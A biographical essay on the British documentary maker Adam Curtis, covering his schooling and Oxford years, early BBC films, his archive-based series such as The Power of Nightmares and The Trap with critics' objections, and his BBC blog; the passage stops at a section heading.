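# Adam Curtis: a professional biography

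## From Oxford to the BBC, 1955 to 1991: his own account and the broadcast record

Adam Curtis (born Kevin Adam Curtis in Dartford, Kent, on 26 May 1955) is a British journalist and documentary maker who has made nearly all his television for the BBC. His best-known works include *The Century of the Self* (2002), on psychoanalysis and consumerism; *The Power of Nightmares* (2004), on Islamism and American neoconservatism; and *HyperNormalisation* (2016), on political paralysis in the West. They are essay films, documentaries that argue an interpretation instead of only recording events. Curtis usually speaks the argument himself over a montage made mainly of existing footage, often shot for another purpose.

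The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) is the United Kingdom's public broadcaster, funded mostly by a household licence fee. BBC One is its main channel. Most of Curtis's series before 2015 aired on BBC Two, which carries more specialised programmes. Curtis has won several television BAFTAs, the country's main screen awards, given by the British Academy of Film and Television Arts.

Almost everything on record about Curtis's life before television comes from Curtis himself, and he gives it reluctantly. "I'm not very interested in personal profiles," he told the critic Chris Darke in a September 2011 interview, *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (also the title of a Curtis series that year). He spoke at more length a few months later to the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist (2012), in *In Conversation with Adam Curtis, Part I*. He was then in his mid-fifties, recalling events from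 thirty or forty years earlier.

### School, collage and a cameraman's son

Curtis grew up in the Kent village of Platt and went to Sevenoaks School on a county scholarship. Other pupils there included Paul Greengrass, later a film director, and Andy Gill, later the guitarist of Gang of Four. The art master, Bob White, ran the art room as a shelter for pupils he thought worth encouraging. He introduced Curtis to the work of Robert Rauschenberg, the American artist who made pictures out of press photographs, cloth and found objects. Curtis told Darke he learned from Rauschenberg's work that art and content are indivisible, so a person could fuse journalism with collage.

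He gives even more weight to John Dos Passos's *U.S.A.*, a trilogy of novels from the 1930s that follows a set of invented characters through the early twentieth century. Their stories are interrupted by "Newsreel" sections, which paste together scraps of public news, and "The Camera Eye" passages, which record one person's private impressions without explanation. Curtis says that everything he makes goes back to it. He told Obrist that he was interested in the gap between living through an event, when nobody knows what it means, and the story that people, and those with power over them, later assemble from the fragments. He also told Obrist that he was about 12 when he found the book on his father's shelf, but in Darke's interview he was about 13 and his father gave it to him. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that the details of his other recollections may also be approximate.

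Curtis's father, Martin Curtis, was a cameraman for Humphrey Jennings, who directed some of the most admired British documentaries of the Second World War. In *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, the Film Comment article he based on the interview, Darke divides British documentary between the austere factual films of John Grierson and the playful essays of Jennings, and remarks that Curtis was practically born into the dispute. But Curtis found the documentaries his father took him to very boring, because they had no story. He credits his father with much of his visual sense, but still calls himself a journalist rather than a documentary maker.

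His politics also came from his family. His grandfather stood for Parliament as a Socialist in seats he could never win. Curtis says he grew suspicious of the left, which seemed to him to retreat into pessimism. But he says his upbringing left him with an interest in how large historical forces affect the hopes of individuals.

### What is known of Oxford

Curtis took a Bachelor of Arts in human sciences at Mansfield College, Oxford. The subject combines biology and the social sciences, and he recalls studying genetics, advanced statistical methods and politics. He stayed on to begin a doctorate and started teaching politics, then left.

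Little else is recorded about Curtis's doctoral study and teaching at Oxford. He spoke to Obrist of "doing a PhD and starting to teach politics", and *Eye of the storm*, a profile in The National, says he taught the subject "briefly". Neither interviewer names a post, a college that employed him, a thesis title or a year. Doctoral students at Oxford often teach undergraduates without a formal appointment, and his words fit that arrangement at least as well as they fit a tutorship. Nothing in his account suggests that he finished the thesis. He was therefore an Oxford academic only in the limited sense that he was a research student who did some teaching.

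The reasons Curtis left academia are clearer than the dates. He hated academic life. To get a doctorate, he said, a student has to find something no one else has done, take possession of it, and fence it off with quotations and references. He also thought universities were becoming cynical and corrupted because of the uncertainty they faced "in the 1980s".

That last phrase is hard to reconcile with the broadcast record. BBC programme listings credit an Adam Curtis as a film director on the legal series *Out of Court* from 1980 to 1982, and by his own account he took a training course and worked for a time on another programme after leaving Oxford. If the listings and that order of events are both right, he had left by 1980, and probably a little earlier. A student born in 1955 who started at the usual age would have finished a first degree in about 1976 or 1977, leaving two or three years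 for research and teaching. Most likely he was speaking loosely in 2012 about a mood that set in around the turn of the decade.

He also gave Obrist an intellectual reason. He had come to feel that power no longer worked the way political journalists described. In his view it ran through consumerism and public relations, through psychotherapy and its language of self-expression, and through scientific ideas that people turned into dreams of technocracy, meaning rule by experts who treat political questions as technical ones. He said that academics had not noticed this, and that he did not yet know how to put it into words. His account calls for some caution, because by 2012 he had made a film or a series on nearly every item in that list, and the later work very likely sharpened his memory of what he sensed at 24.

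### The training film and the talking dogs

Curtis had no plan when someone suggested the BBC. He applied "at random" and got a job. For one of its training courses, he made a short film comparing the designer clothes in pop videos with the design of weapons, in which he had a fashion designer and a weapons designer discuss their work. Curtis told Obrist that the head of the course found this so ridiculous that he sent him to work on the silliest programme in the world.

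This was *That's Life!*, a very popular consumer-affairs show presented by Esther Rantzen, which mixed serious investigations of swindles and negligence with comic items about odd vegetables and gifted pets. Curtis made films about talking and singing dogs. His former colleagues at Oxford thought he had gone mad, but he loved the work.

He has since treated the job as his real education. "I learned how to do trash," he said, and a few years later he worked out that he could use the methods of trash television to tell stories about political power that political journalists were missing. By trash methods he meant jokes, silliness, knowing references to popular culture, and above all storytelling and emotion. The format of *That's Life!* supports his claim. The programme moved from a damaged family to a singing dog within minutes, and viewers accepted the change of tone. Sudden changes of tone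 are among the most recognisable features of Curtis's later films. The training film had already worked that way, by setting side by side two things that polite opinion kept apart.

Curtis told Darke that when he was "just starting" at the BBC, he cut together speeches by Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister from 1979, with the Sex Pistols song "I Wanna Be Me". His point was that punk and Thatcherism had the same ideal, a free individual whom nobody could control. Some of his friends stopped speaking to him for a long time. He does not say that it was broadcast, and his word is the only source for the story. If it is accurate, he already had the technique and one of the central arguments of his later career before he spent most of a decade making conventional television.

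Curtis's first listed credit, *Out of Court*, was fairly conventional. TVARK's *Out of Court* describes it as a BBC Two magazine show (a programme of several short items) in which Sue Cook and David Jessel led viewers through the law in a "fun but earnest manner".

### The documentaries of 1983 to 1989

From 1983 Curtis worked on full-length documentaries, mostly single films within existing BBC series. The dates and channels below come from the listings in *Radio Times*, the BBC's programme magazine, now online as BBC Genome.

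| First broadcast | Film | Channel | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 1983 | *Just Another Day*: "Selfridges" | BBC Two | Behind the scenes at a London department store |
| 19 April 1983 | *Just Another Day*: "The Seaside" | BBC Two | A day in the resort of Walton-on-the-Naze |
| 19 July 1983 | *Trumpets and Typewriters* | BBC One | The history of war reporting |
| 4 September 1984 | *Inquiry*: "The Great British Housing Disaster" | BBC Two | The faulty tower blocks of the 1960s |
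| 26 October 1984 | *Italians*: "The Mayor of Montemilone" | BBC One | A communist mayor in a small Italian town |
| 30 October 1984 | *The Cost of Treachery* | BBC One | The failed British and American attempt to overthrow Albania's government |
| 30 April 1987 | *40 Minutes*: "Bombay Hotel" | BBC Two | The Taj Mahal Palace Hotel and the slums of the same city |
| From 20 April 1988 | *An Ocean Apart* (seven parts) | BBC One | Relations between Britain and the United States since the First World War |
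| 19 January 1989 | *40 Minutes*: "The Kingdom of Fun" | BBC Two | A giant shopping centre in Gateshead |
| 14 June 1989 | *Inside Story*: "The Road to Terror" | BBC One | The Iranian revolution |

"Selfridges" is usually described as Curtis's debut. Noble (2024), in *This Candid Selfridges Documentary Is The First Film Adam Curtis Directed*, calls it that and adds that he made only one film in the series, but the listing for "The Seaside" contradicts the second claim. Given his earlier years on *Out of Court*, "Selfridges" could only be his first full-length film. Even that is uncertain, because ScreenSearch's *Where to watch Adam Curtis in the UK* credits him with directing *Wedding Day* in 1982, though no broadcast listing has so far confirmed this.

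The Selfridges film is a gentle portrait of a workplace, narrated by John Pitman. A perfume seller sprays everyone within reach, a hat salesman admits he dislikes wearing hats, and two elderly women who look like shoppers turn out to be store detectives. Curtis has since said that he was never interested in the observational tradition, in which the camera watches people and the film-maker offers no argument, and that he finds it dull. But he began fairly close to it, and he was good at getting people to talk.

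#### "The Great British Housing Disaster"

The film of September 1984 is the most substantial of the early works and the one critics have returned to. TView's *Inquiry* credits Curtis as both director and producer. The film addresses the narrow question of how British councils came to build flats so badly in the 1960s that thousands had to be demolished within about twenty years. Its subject is construction and who profited from it, and Finn points out in *The Great British Housing Disaster* that the narrator sets aside the familiar story of crime and misery on high-rise estates at the start.

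According to Brooks in *Adam Curtis*, the Conservative housing minister, Keith Joseph, set a target of 400,000 new homes a year in 1963. Labour promised 500,000 in its 1964 manifesto and won the election. To reach such numbers, its housing minister, Richard Crossman, subsidised contractors who used "system building", in which factories cast concrete panels and crews bolted them together on site. Large firms such as Wimpey and McAlpine then courted council leaders with package deals. Because the new systems seemed too complicated for a council to manage, the contractor offered to take over everything, which came to include choosing the architect and checking the work.

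The firms profited by building fast and cheaply, and their labourers, many of them unskilled, earned more the faster they worked. These incentives led to faulty construction. Men who had worked on the sites told Curtis on camera that when a bolt or tie did not fit they left it out, assuming tension would hold the panel in place. But the towers had no central frame and depended entirely on the fixings between panels for their strength. Damp got in, concrete broke away and fell, and engineers who opened up the walls found a high proportion of the bolts missing. The government had set up a watchdog, the National Building Agency, but its managing director, Cleeve Barr, conceded in the film that its role had been hollow. Councils that knew their blocks were unsafe could not afford to empty them, so they had to publicly defend keeping tenants there.

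The last and bleakest part of the film is about the repairs. An official of the Association of Metropolitan Authorities, which represented big-city councils, explained that the only remedies available were themselves untried and that some were already failing. According to TheTVDB (2012), some of the people selling the remedies had sold the original systems.

Much of this will be familiar from the later films. Politicians commit themselves to a number, trust a technical system to deliver it, and end up with something nobody wanted. Finn also finds here Curtis's lasting anger at the way power hides behind false complexity, which describes the package deal well. But money and electoral competition drive the story. Neither Finn nor Brooks mentions a single philosopher, psychologist or economist in it, whereas the later films characteristically begin with a thinker whose theory spreads into the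 wider world.

The film's style is further from Curtis's later work than its subject is. David Jones, the reporter, speaks the commentary, and there is no pop music. Brooks still calls the film an early glimpse of the trademark style, without saying where it shows. Finn recognises Curtis in the editing, which builds a complicated story out of interviews and news clips, while according to TheTVDB the narrative thread and the personal voice are missing. TheTVDB's judgement seems the most accurate. Building a case from interviews and clips was standard practice in current affairs television, and here the clips serve as evidence for what the narrator says. Finn himself accepts that in the 1980s Curtis "could have properly been called a journalistic filmmaker", and thinks the label stopped fitting later.

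#### The two films of 1989

One of the council leaders the contractors had courted was T. Dan Smith, the Labour leader of Newcastle in the early 1960s, who later went to prison for corruption. Curtis returned to him in "The Kingdom of Fun". Its main subject is John Hall, who developed the MetroCentre in Gateshead, across the river from Newcastle. The MetroCentre was then the largest shopping and leisure complex in Europe. According to TheTVDB's *40 Minutes* (2017), which credits Curtis as writer and director, the film compares Hall's plans for regenerating the north-east of England with Smith's. Smith appears in archive footage and the actor Ian Holm narrates, according to TView's *The Kingdom of Fun*. Smith had wanted to remake the region through public planning and Hall through shopping, so the comparison also raises the question of what replaced planning when people lost faith in it.

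"The Road to Terror", five months later, comes closest to an essay film. Iranian revolutionaries living in exile in Paris describe how their hopes ended in executions, while the city around them prepares to celebrate the two-hundredth anniversary of the French Revolution. The programme description in TheTVDB's *The Road to Terror* (2012) states the thesis outright: behind its strange images, the Iranian revolution followed the same path from liberation to repression as France had. That is an interpretation, one that a historian could dispute, and the setting in Paris makes the argument visible before anyone speaks. Still, Curtis did not deliver it himself. RMDB's *The Road to Terror* lists the journalist Tom Bower as the reporter. (The same database dates the film to December 1989 and TheTVDB puts it on BBC Two. The *Radio Times* listing, made at the time, is the better authority on both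 points.)

Curtis is not the voice of any of the four early films whose narrator or reporter is on record. Part of the reason may be the BBC's usual division of labour, in which a director working on an established series took on its format. The reason was also partly technical, as The Independent traces his style to an editing system that arrived in the 1990s and let him place shots freely instead of in sequence. Curtis has no listed film between June 1989 and June 1992, when *Pandora's Box* began on BBC Two.

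## The archive series on BBC Two, 1992 to 2011: what the films argue and how they are made

*Pandora's Box* began on 11 June 1992, with Curtis as narrator. Over the next nineteen years he made seven series for BBC Two, six of them major works.

| Series | First shown | Parts | Thesis | Central figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pandora's Box* | June to July 1992 | 6 | Experts who tried to run societies on scientific lines lost control of the results | Soviet planners, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana |
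| *The Mayfair Set* | July to August 1999 | 4 | Financiers revived the stock market and took power from politicians | James Goldsmith, Jim Slater, David Stirling, Tiny Rowland |
| *The Century of the Self* | March to April 2002 | 4 | Businesses and politicians used Freud's ideas to manage people through their desires | Sigmund Freud, Anna Freud, Edward Bernays |
| *The Power of Nightmares* | October to November 2004 | 3 | Politicians regained authority by exaggerating a hidden terrorist network | Sayyid Qutb, Leo Strauss |
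| *The Trap* | March 2007 | 3 | A model of people as selfish calculators narrowed the meaning of freedom | John Nash, James Buchanan, R. D. Laing, Isaiah Berlin |
| *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* | May to June 2011 | 3 | Faith in self-regulating systems, encouraged by computers, weakened the belief that people can change society | Ayn Rand, Alan Greenspan, George Price |

The other series, *The Living Dead* (1995), is three films about how politicians and others manipulate national and personal memory.

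### The turn in *Pandora's Box*

Curtis grew up thinking of the scientist as a hero in a white coat. In 1992 he said he wanted to find out how that image had become so tainted. He blamed technocracy, and each film follows a group of experts who promised to solve a political problem by technical means.

The opening film is about the Soviet Union. The Bolsheviks wanted to make their people rational, and the theorist Aleksei Gastev built a machine for this purpose. Engineers became powerful enough to worry the party, so Stalin arrested 2,000 of them in 1930, and the engineering schools gave loyal replacements a deliberately narrow training. The new engineers planned everything. They copied the steel city of Magnitogorsk from Gary, Indiana, and put up metal trees because real ones would not grow on the steppe. Managers met their targets literally. Trains made long journeys just to meet a target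 for tonnes carried per kilometre, and factories made bigger sofas and chandeliers when the plan counted materials used. In the 1960s the planners used computers to calculate from surveys what consumers wanted, but consumers no longer wanted the goods by the time the factories had made them.

The other films deal with American nuclear strategy, British economic policy, the insecticide DDT, Nkrumah's dam on the Volta and nuclear power. Curtis also questions the critics of science. Towards the end of the DDT film, the political scientist Langdon Winner suggests that ecology, too, may be a case of people reading their own ideals into nature. Curtis gives business motives a role alongside ideas. In the nuclear film, General Electric and Westinghouse sell enlarged versions of submarine reactors for business reasons, although American regulators had learned by 1964 that a large core might melt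 through its container. "The Great British Housing Disaster" makes a similar argument about contractors who sold councils a system that nobody had properly tested.

The style had changed much more. A reporter read the commentary in the housing film, and the clips served as evidence. Curtis narrates *Pandora's Box* himself, carries one argument across its six films and uses footage from any source. *Design for Dreaming*, an American promotional film of the 1950s, supplies much of the title sequence, and scenes from a giant-spider movie and an insect cartoon accompany the history of DDT. These scenes convey and make fun of the mood in which Americans welcomed the insecticide, rather than serving as evidence about it. But Curtis still relied heavily on witnesses. The Soviet film alone has more than a dozen, including a Moscow taxi driver and the head of a toothbrush factory.

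Curtis has described the new style as an accident. He told an interviewer in 2021 that he had been close to tears in the cutting room because he could find nothing to illustrate a film about economics. Expecting to be sacked, he took footage from the BBC archive, and at one point the film included talking squirrels. He also said he was just starting out in television, which cannot be right because he had been directing for about ten years. The rest is believable, because economic policy is hard to show on film.

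### How Curtis builds a film

Curtis told Darke that under the artifice his films are "quite ploddy" historical essays. The work begins with reading and interviews. He researched *The Power of Nightmares* for about six months. When viewers asked for his sources, he published a list in *Power of Nightmares background* (Curtis, 2005). The list recommends the French scholar Gilles Kepel's histories of Islamism.

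He then looks for a few people through whose lives he can tell the story, as Émile Zola did in his novels. He used the Freud family to tell the history of consumerism, and a group of London financiers to tell the history of the stock market. He argues for an interpretation at the beginning and end of each film, and the story in between is meant to support it. Curtis maintains that viewers can therefore accept the story and reject the interpretation, but the two are harder to separate in practice because he has already chosen people who fit his interpretation.

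*The flow*, a review of *The Trap* in the London Review of Books, lists the shots in a 26-second passage. Curtis is saying that a simplified economic model of human beings took over the idea of democracy, so that freedom came to mean getting whatever one wants. Viewers have less than half a minute to think about this very large historical claim. On screen are a woman's eye lit by a flickering light, girls laughing in a car, the American flag, a family in a golf buggy, an empty corridor and a woman whom the camera pursues past the cosmetics in a supermarket. The piano theme from the horror film *Halloween* plays throughout. The supermarket illustrates the point about consumers. Most of the other shots illustrate nothing in particular, but together with the music they suggest loneliness and threat.

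Elsewhere Curtis uses music that clashes with the picture. In *The Power of Nightmares* he set footage of dancing Islamists to "Baby, It's Cold Outside" to undercut what he called an unreasoned fear of them. Some images have no intended meaning. An owl in the same series puzzled viewers, and Darke took it for the owl of Minerva, a classical emblem of wisdom. Curtis said he used it because he was desperate for shots, he thought on the day before transmission.

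Curtis spends much of his life in the BBC archive, and the cameraman he most admires there is Erik Durschmied, who worked for BBC current affairs in the 1960s and 1970s. The two had never met when Curtis spoke to Darke in 2011. Curtis values Durschmied's eye for shots that keep their power when he shows them to people out of context, a quality archive montage depends on because the editor discards the report a shot came from. His favourite example is a 1968 film by Durschmied and the reporter James Mossman about a family near San Francisco, and he later built much of *It Felt Like a Kiss* around a woman's face from it. Curtis got images and a standard for choosing them from Durschmied, but he has credited Mossman for the montage technique itself.

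#### One embrace in two films

Curtis has used the same famous news footage of President Bill Clinton embracing the White House intern Monica Lewinsky in a line of well-wishers to tell two different stories. In *The Power of Nightmares*, it is part of an account of how the American right tried to drive Clinton from office, and the embrace matters because his enemies could use it. In *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, Curtis slows the footage down so that viewers notice how Lewinsky looks at Clinton, and plays Leonard Cohen's "Suzanne" over it.

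When Darke asked him about the difference, Curtis said the later version was not ironic: "They were in love, I decided." Other journalists had decided the opposite, and he wanted to take seriously the possibility that they were. With "decided", he acknowledges that he chose this interpretation. The footage shows two people embracing, but it doesn't establish what they felt or what the embrace meant politically. Curtis supplies both meanings through the speed of the footage, the song and the surrounding story. In 2004 he could support the political reading with interviews and documents, whereas the love story rests mainly on his reading of a face.

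### Financiers and Freudians

*The Mayfair Set* is the most novelistic of the series. It follows financiers who bought old companies that had worked closely with the state, and broke them up. Admirers say they re-energised Britain and critics call it looting, but Curtis thought both could agree that they had revived a stock market moribund since the 1930s. He liked them as characters, "buccaneers" who released forces that eventually destroyed them. Many people refused to speak to him. He ended the series with James Goldsmith's memorial service, where he filmed Rupert Murdoch and members of Margaret Thatcher's circle among the mourners.

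In *The Century of the Self* Curtis moved from the subject of money to desire. Freud taught that unconscious drives govern people, and his nephew Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, showed American companies how to sell to those drives. Politicians later adopted the same approach and tried to find out what voters wanted instead of persuading them of anything. Curtis told Darke that the series' argument was very close to neoconservatism, because he was saying that individualism weakens the bonds between people, but many viewers took it for a left-wing attack on business.

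### *The Power of Nightmares* and the quarrel over it

The next series started as a study of modern conservatism, and Curtis planned an episode on Ayn Rand, the novelist who advocated extreme individualism. His research led him to the neoconservatives and then to Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian school inspector who became the most influential thinker of modern Islamism. Qutb had read Nietzsche, Marx and T. S. Eliot. Curtis concluded that Qutb belonged to the same reaction against liberal society as the American right, and dropped the Rand episode.

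The three films tell the two stories in parallel. Qutb visits the United States in the late 1940s and recoils from its individualism. Back in Egypt he calls for a revolutionary vanguard, and he is tortured in prison and hanged in 1966. His follower Ayman al-Zawahiri helps to plan a revolution, but the masses do not rise. Meanwhile, American liberals disillusioned by the social programmes of the 1960s turn to the philosopher Leo Strauss. They decide that the country needs a common enemy to hold it together, so they exaggerate Soviet power. In the 1980s both movements support the war against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and each believes it has brought down the Soviet Union, which Curtis says was collapsing anyway. Both then fail in the 1990s. The Islamists lose popular support through their violence in Egypt and Algeria, and the neoconservatives cannot turn Americans against Clinton.

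In the last film, Curtis makes the disputed argument that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the neoconservatives based a war on a picture of al-Qaeda as a disciplined worldwide network, although investigators found hardly any of the sleeper cells they expected. He traces this picture to the prosecution of Osama bin Laden for the 1998 bombings of two American embassies. To try bin Laden in his absence, prosecutors had to show that he headed a criminal organisation, and they paid a former associate, Jamal al-Fadl, who described one called al-Qaeda.

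The parallel gave Curtis his most famous scene, in which Qutb watches young Americans dance to "Baby, It's Cold Outside". The Brooklyn Rail (2012) called the scene brilliant but warned that a taste for such fateful encounters could lead Curtis astray. In *It Becomes a Self-fulfilling Thing*, the film-maker Errol Morris teased him for arguing that a songwriter had brought down the World Trade Center. Curtis admitted that the scene was a "construction", but defended it as a dramatic way to show how an experience feeds an idea and how an idea has consequences, even if no one intends them.

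This answer also bears on the charge of conspiracy theory. Bertram (2004), in *The Power of Nightmares*, quoted the columnist David Aaronovitch, who thought the argument "as subtle as a house-brick" because a few scheming neoconservatives seemed to be behind everything. Curtis told Morris that conspiracies never work out as planned, and that he thought the neoconservatives sincerely believed in their phantom. The synopsis on the Festival de Cannes' *THE POWER OF NIGHTMARES* page likewise describes politicians as having "stumbled on" the use of fear. But witnesses in the films also accuse neoconservatives of knowingly using false evidence against the Soviet Union and Clinton, so Aaronovitch's reading was not unreasonable.

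#### Inside the BBC, and at Cannes

Peter Horrocks, who ran BBC Current Affairs, was an executive producer of the series. Curtis told Darke that Horrocks saw it as a good corrective to a story that had possibly become oversimplified. Lawyers checked the films, but Curtis says he never had to take them to the department that rules on editorial policy. The BBC could also balance them with other programmes. Curtis remembers the BBC as sensitive about the series but not frightened, though it looked more nervous at the time. In Arthur's *please see this as soon as possible* (2005), a repost of his article for the Village Voice, Curtis recalled "serious worries" about the public's reaction, and the BBC cut back its publicity after kidnappers in Iraq murdered the British hostage Kenneth Bigley.

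Some colleagues were angry that Curtis had accused journalists, along with politicians and terrorism experts, of spreading an apocalyptic fantasy. "They hate me in BBC Current Affairs," he told Darke the year after the broadcast. By 2011 he was joking that he had given them a good kicking and they had tried to give him one back.

The Cannes Film Festival then asked for a cinema version. According to BBC News' *Cannes to screen BBC's Nightmares* (2005), Curtis set about cutting the three-hour series to two and a half hours, and he showed the result there in May 2005. No American network would broadcast the series. Curtis said that one network chief had told him "We would get slaughtered", and in The Nation's *The Power of Nightmares* he blamed fear of possible reactions. Morris noted another obstacle, that the BBC had cleared its archive material for use only in the United Kingdom. Relying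 on archive footage kept production costs low but made the films expensive to export. Americans could see them at festivals, in a brief New York cinema run and on the internet. Curtis told Darke in 2011 that he had preferred free copies online to a distributor, but in 2005 he told The Nation that he was very keen to have the documentary shown in the United States.

#### After the London bombings

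On 7 July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The Australian channel SBS, which was about to show the series, postponed it until December. Later in July the BBC broadcast *The New Al-Qaeda*, in which the reporter Peter Taylor began by rejecting the idea that the threat was a nightmare dreamt up by politicians. But Cummings (2005) reported in *TV UK, 28 July* that Taylor's producer accepted that Curtis had always expected an attack and that the bombings did not refute him. The producer was troubled by a cruder version of the argument, in which neoconservatives had simply invented terrorism, which had become accepted wisdom in parts of the BBC.

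At Cannes, two months before the London bombings, Curtis had already told BBC News that he was not denying a terrorist threat. In August he replied to his critics in a Guardian article, which The Himalayan Times also ran as *Creating Islamist phantoms* (2005). He wrote that the danger came from individuals and groups "linked only by an idea", and that the bombings confirmed this. Experts who had described a central command now spoke of an "evil ideology". He feared they would exaggerate that too, and that a campaign against Islamism as a whole would push marginalised young men towards its violent fringe.

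The reply claimed too much. The bombers were British, which suited Curtis's argument, but a parliamentary committee concluded in 2006 that two of them had probably been in contact with al-Qaeda figures in Pakistan. In Prospect's *A real nightmare* (2005), the terrorism journalist Peter Bergen called the series arguably the most important film yet about the war on terror, but he rejected its thesis. He pointed to substantial evidence that bin Laden and a small group founded al-Qaeda in 1988, and that it grew into the disciplined organisation behind the attacks of 2001. Curtis was therefore wrong if he meant that prosecutors and politicians had invented the organisation. He had much better grounds for doubting that it commanded a network of hidden cells across the West.

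### *The Trap* and Max Steuer's objection

In *The Trap*, Curtis returned to the Cold War strategists of *Pandora's Box* and their use of game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others choose. Curtis argues that John Nash, who had undiagnosed paranoid schizophrenia at the time, built game theory on a belief that people are suspicious and selfish. In his account, economists, psychiatrists and biologists then came to similar views of human nature, and governments redesigned public services to fit them.

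The economist Max Steuer, of the London School of Economics, attacked this account in *Adam Curtis's paranoia* (Prospect, 2007). He wrote that game theory studies how people take account of each other's likely responses, and does not tell anyone to treat life as a competition. Most of the recent work, he added, was about cooperation. He also thought Curtis absurdly overrated the power of academics. In Steuer's view, James Buchanan, the economist who argued that officials pursue their own interests, was repeating what Machiavelli and Adam Smith had known, and could not have made dedicated public servants selfish by saying so.

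Steuer is right about the mathematics. Curtis presents Nash as having proved that a society of self-interested people would be stable. Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium, a set of strategies, possibly involving random choices, from which no player can gain by changing alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Suppose two people get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim 0. Each gets more points by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1. The players also don't have to be selfish. If each cares about the other's points as much as their own, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other does, and game theory predicts that they will cooperate.

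Curtis's best anecdote has the same weakness. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, tried their games on secretaries, who cooperated instead of betraying each other. But according to a report of one such experiment, the two women had agreed beforehand to split the winnings equally. This agreement changed the game, so their behaviour did not refute the theory.

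Steuer is less fair to the rest of the series. He describes the psychiatrist R. D. Laing as its lone defender of human values, but Curtis shows Laing using game theory to portray families as places of selfish manoeuvre, and so helping to destroy trust in public institutions. On camera, Buchanan goes beyond the truism that politicians are human and calls people who act from a sense of public duty "zealots". Steuer also ignores the mechanism Curtis describes, in which British governments set performance targets on the assumption that staff would respond to incentives, and staff cheated. Hospitals employed a "hello nurse" to greet patients so that they would count as seen, and managers took the wheels off trolleys and called them beds.

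These examples show that targets can corrupt a service, but not that game theory was responsible. *Pandora's Box* includes a counterexample, in which Soviet managers sent trains on pointless journeys to meet a quota without drawing on Nash's work. The critic in the London Review of Books found the thesis about freedom plausible, but objected that Curtis could not demonstrate it by moving between sciences as if they had converged by themselves.

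### *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*

By 2011 three parts of the BBC were funding Curtis. He could do much as he liked provided it cost very little, and he used this freedom to experiment. *All Watched Over*, which takes its title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, is about the belief that networks of people, markets or living things will regulate themselves through feedback if nobody tries to direct them. Curtis argues that computers encouraged this belief and gave people a simplified view of the world.

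Curtis finally gives Rand an episode here. He follows her ideas to Silicon Valley and to her disciple Alan Greenspan, who became head of the American central bank. He also tells how Rand's affair with a younger follower, Nathaniel Branden, broke up her circle of supposedly perfect rationalists. He told Darke that in 2004 he had lacked the courage to make a film that was both analytical and about emotion. The affair shows that Rand could not live by her own theory, but it is little evidence of whether markets regulate themselves.

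The second film is about ecology and the idea that nature keeps itself in balance. The third connects the Congo's history of exploitation and war to the life of George Price, a geneticist who worked on the mathematics of altruism. Curtis called the third film "really bonkers" and was proudest of it. In it he criticised a mood he saw among the Western middle classes, who had watched attempts to improve places like the Congo fail and now used science to tell themselves that human nature is fixed and nothing can be done.

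## The blog and the online films, 2009 to 2025: what changed when he left the schedule

On BBC Two, Curtis had to cut his films to fit a slot, usually about an hour long. From 2009 he also worked outside the broadcast schedule, on a BBC blog, in theatres and concert halls, and from 2015 on iPlayer, the BBC's online viewing service.

### The blog

Curtis wrote the blog *The Medium and the Message* on the BBC website from 2009 to 2016. A typical post was a long story with archive films embedded in the text. In a television series he might use four seconds of an old report, but blog readers could often watch all of it and judge whether it supported what he had written. He still chose which reports they saw.

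Much of this work was curation. In *Culture is a smokescreen* (2021), an interview for the British Film Institute, Curtis said that he sits through a lot of rubbish, which many colleagues can't be bothered to do, and now and then finds something good. In *The Ghosts in the Living Room* (2011), he collected decades of factual reports about poltergeists and remarked that they reveal more about television than about ghosts.

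#### "The Curse of TINA"

TINA stands for "there is no alternative", a slogan of Margaret Thatcher's. In September 2011, three years after the banking crash, Curtis asked why nobody had come up with a new idea for running the economy. He blamed think tanks, which exist to produce ideas but which he argued had become public relations for the existing order. INET's *Adam Curtis on the history of economic think tanks in the UK* repeats his conclusion that they "have made thinking impossible".

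His example is the Institute of Economic Affairs. Antony Fisher, who made his fortune from battery chickens, founded it in 1955 after the economist Friedrich Hayek advised him to win over intellectuals instead of standing for Parliament. Fisher's partner Oliver Smedley later went into pirate radio. In 1966 Smedley shot dead a business rival, Reg Calvert, and was acquitted by a jury.

Alex Massie complained in The Spectator that Curtis needed all this colour because ideas did not interest him. But Curtis was writing about how people sell an economic doctrine, so the founders' methods matter, even though the shooting has no bearing on whether free-market economics is sound. The institute's views were far from the consensus in 1955, but by the 1980s, partly through its work, they were government policy. Curtis's own example therefore counts against his claim that think tanks prevent such changes.

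A month later he wrote about the other side, in a post on the radicals of 1968 kept in the BBC's web archive (2011). He argued that fear had made the British left pessimistic, that this pessimism had paralysed it for two decades, and that the pessimism was as much a choice as the ideology of modern capitalism. Ten years later he returned to the argument on a much larger scale.

#### "What the Fluck!"

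The title of Curtis's December 2013 post comes from the birth name of the actress Diana Dors, Diana Fluck. In the post, Curtis connects her 1960 confessions in the News of the World to the surveillance scandals of his own day through Tamara Mellon, a founder of the Jimmy Choo shoe company, whose father had been Dors's lover.

Curtis thought journalists had told the public about plenty of scandals but had not explained how they fitted together. His model was McClure's Magazine, which exposed corruption in American companies and city governments in the early 1900s. Its editor, Sam McClure, concluded that the institutions meant to protect the public could no longer cope with new concentrations of industrial power. Curtis wanted a modern equivalent, "an imaginative leap that pulls all the scandals together".

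The American blog emptywheel (2013) replied within days that reporters were already describing the scale and nature of the corruption, and that Curtis was obscuring them from the public. Curtis was asking for an explanation rather than more facts, so the reply partly misses his point. But his own model, McClure's, supports the reporters, because it earned its authority through years of documented investigation, and McClure drew his large conclusion from that work.

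### Theatre, concerts and television shorts

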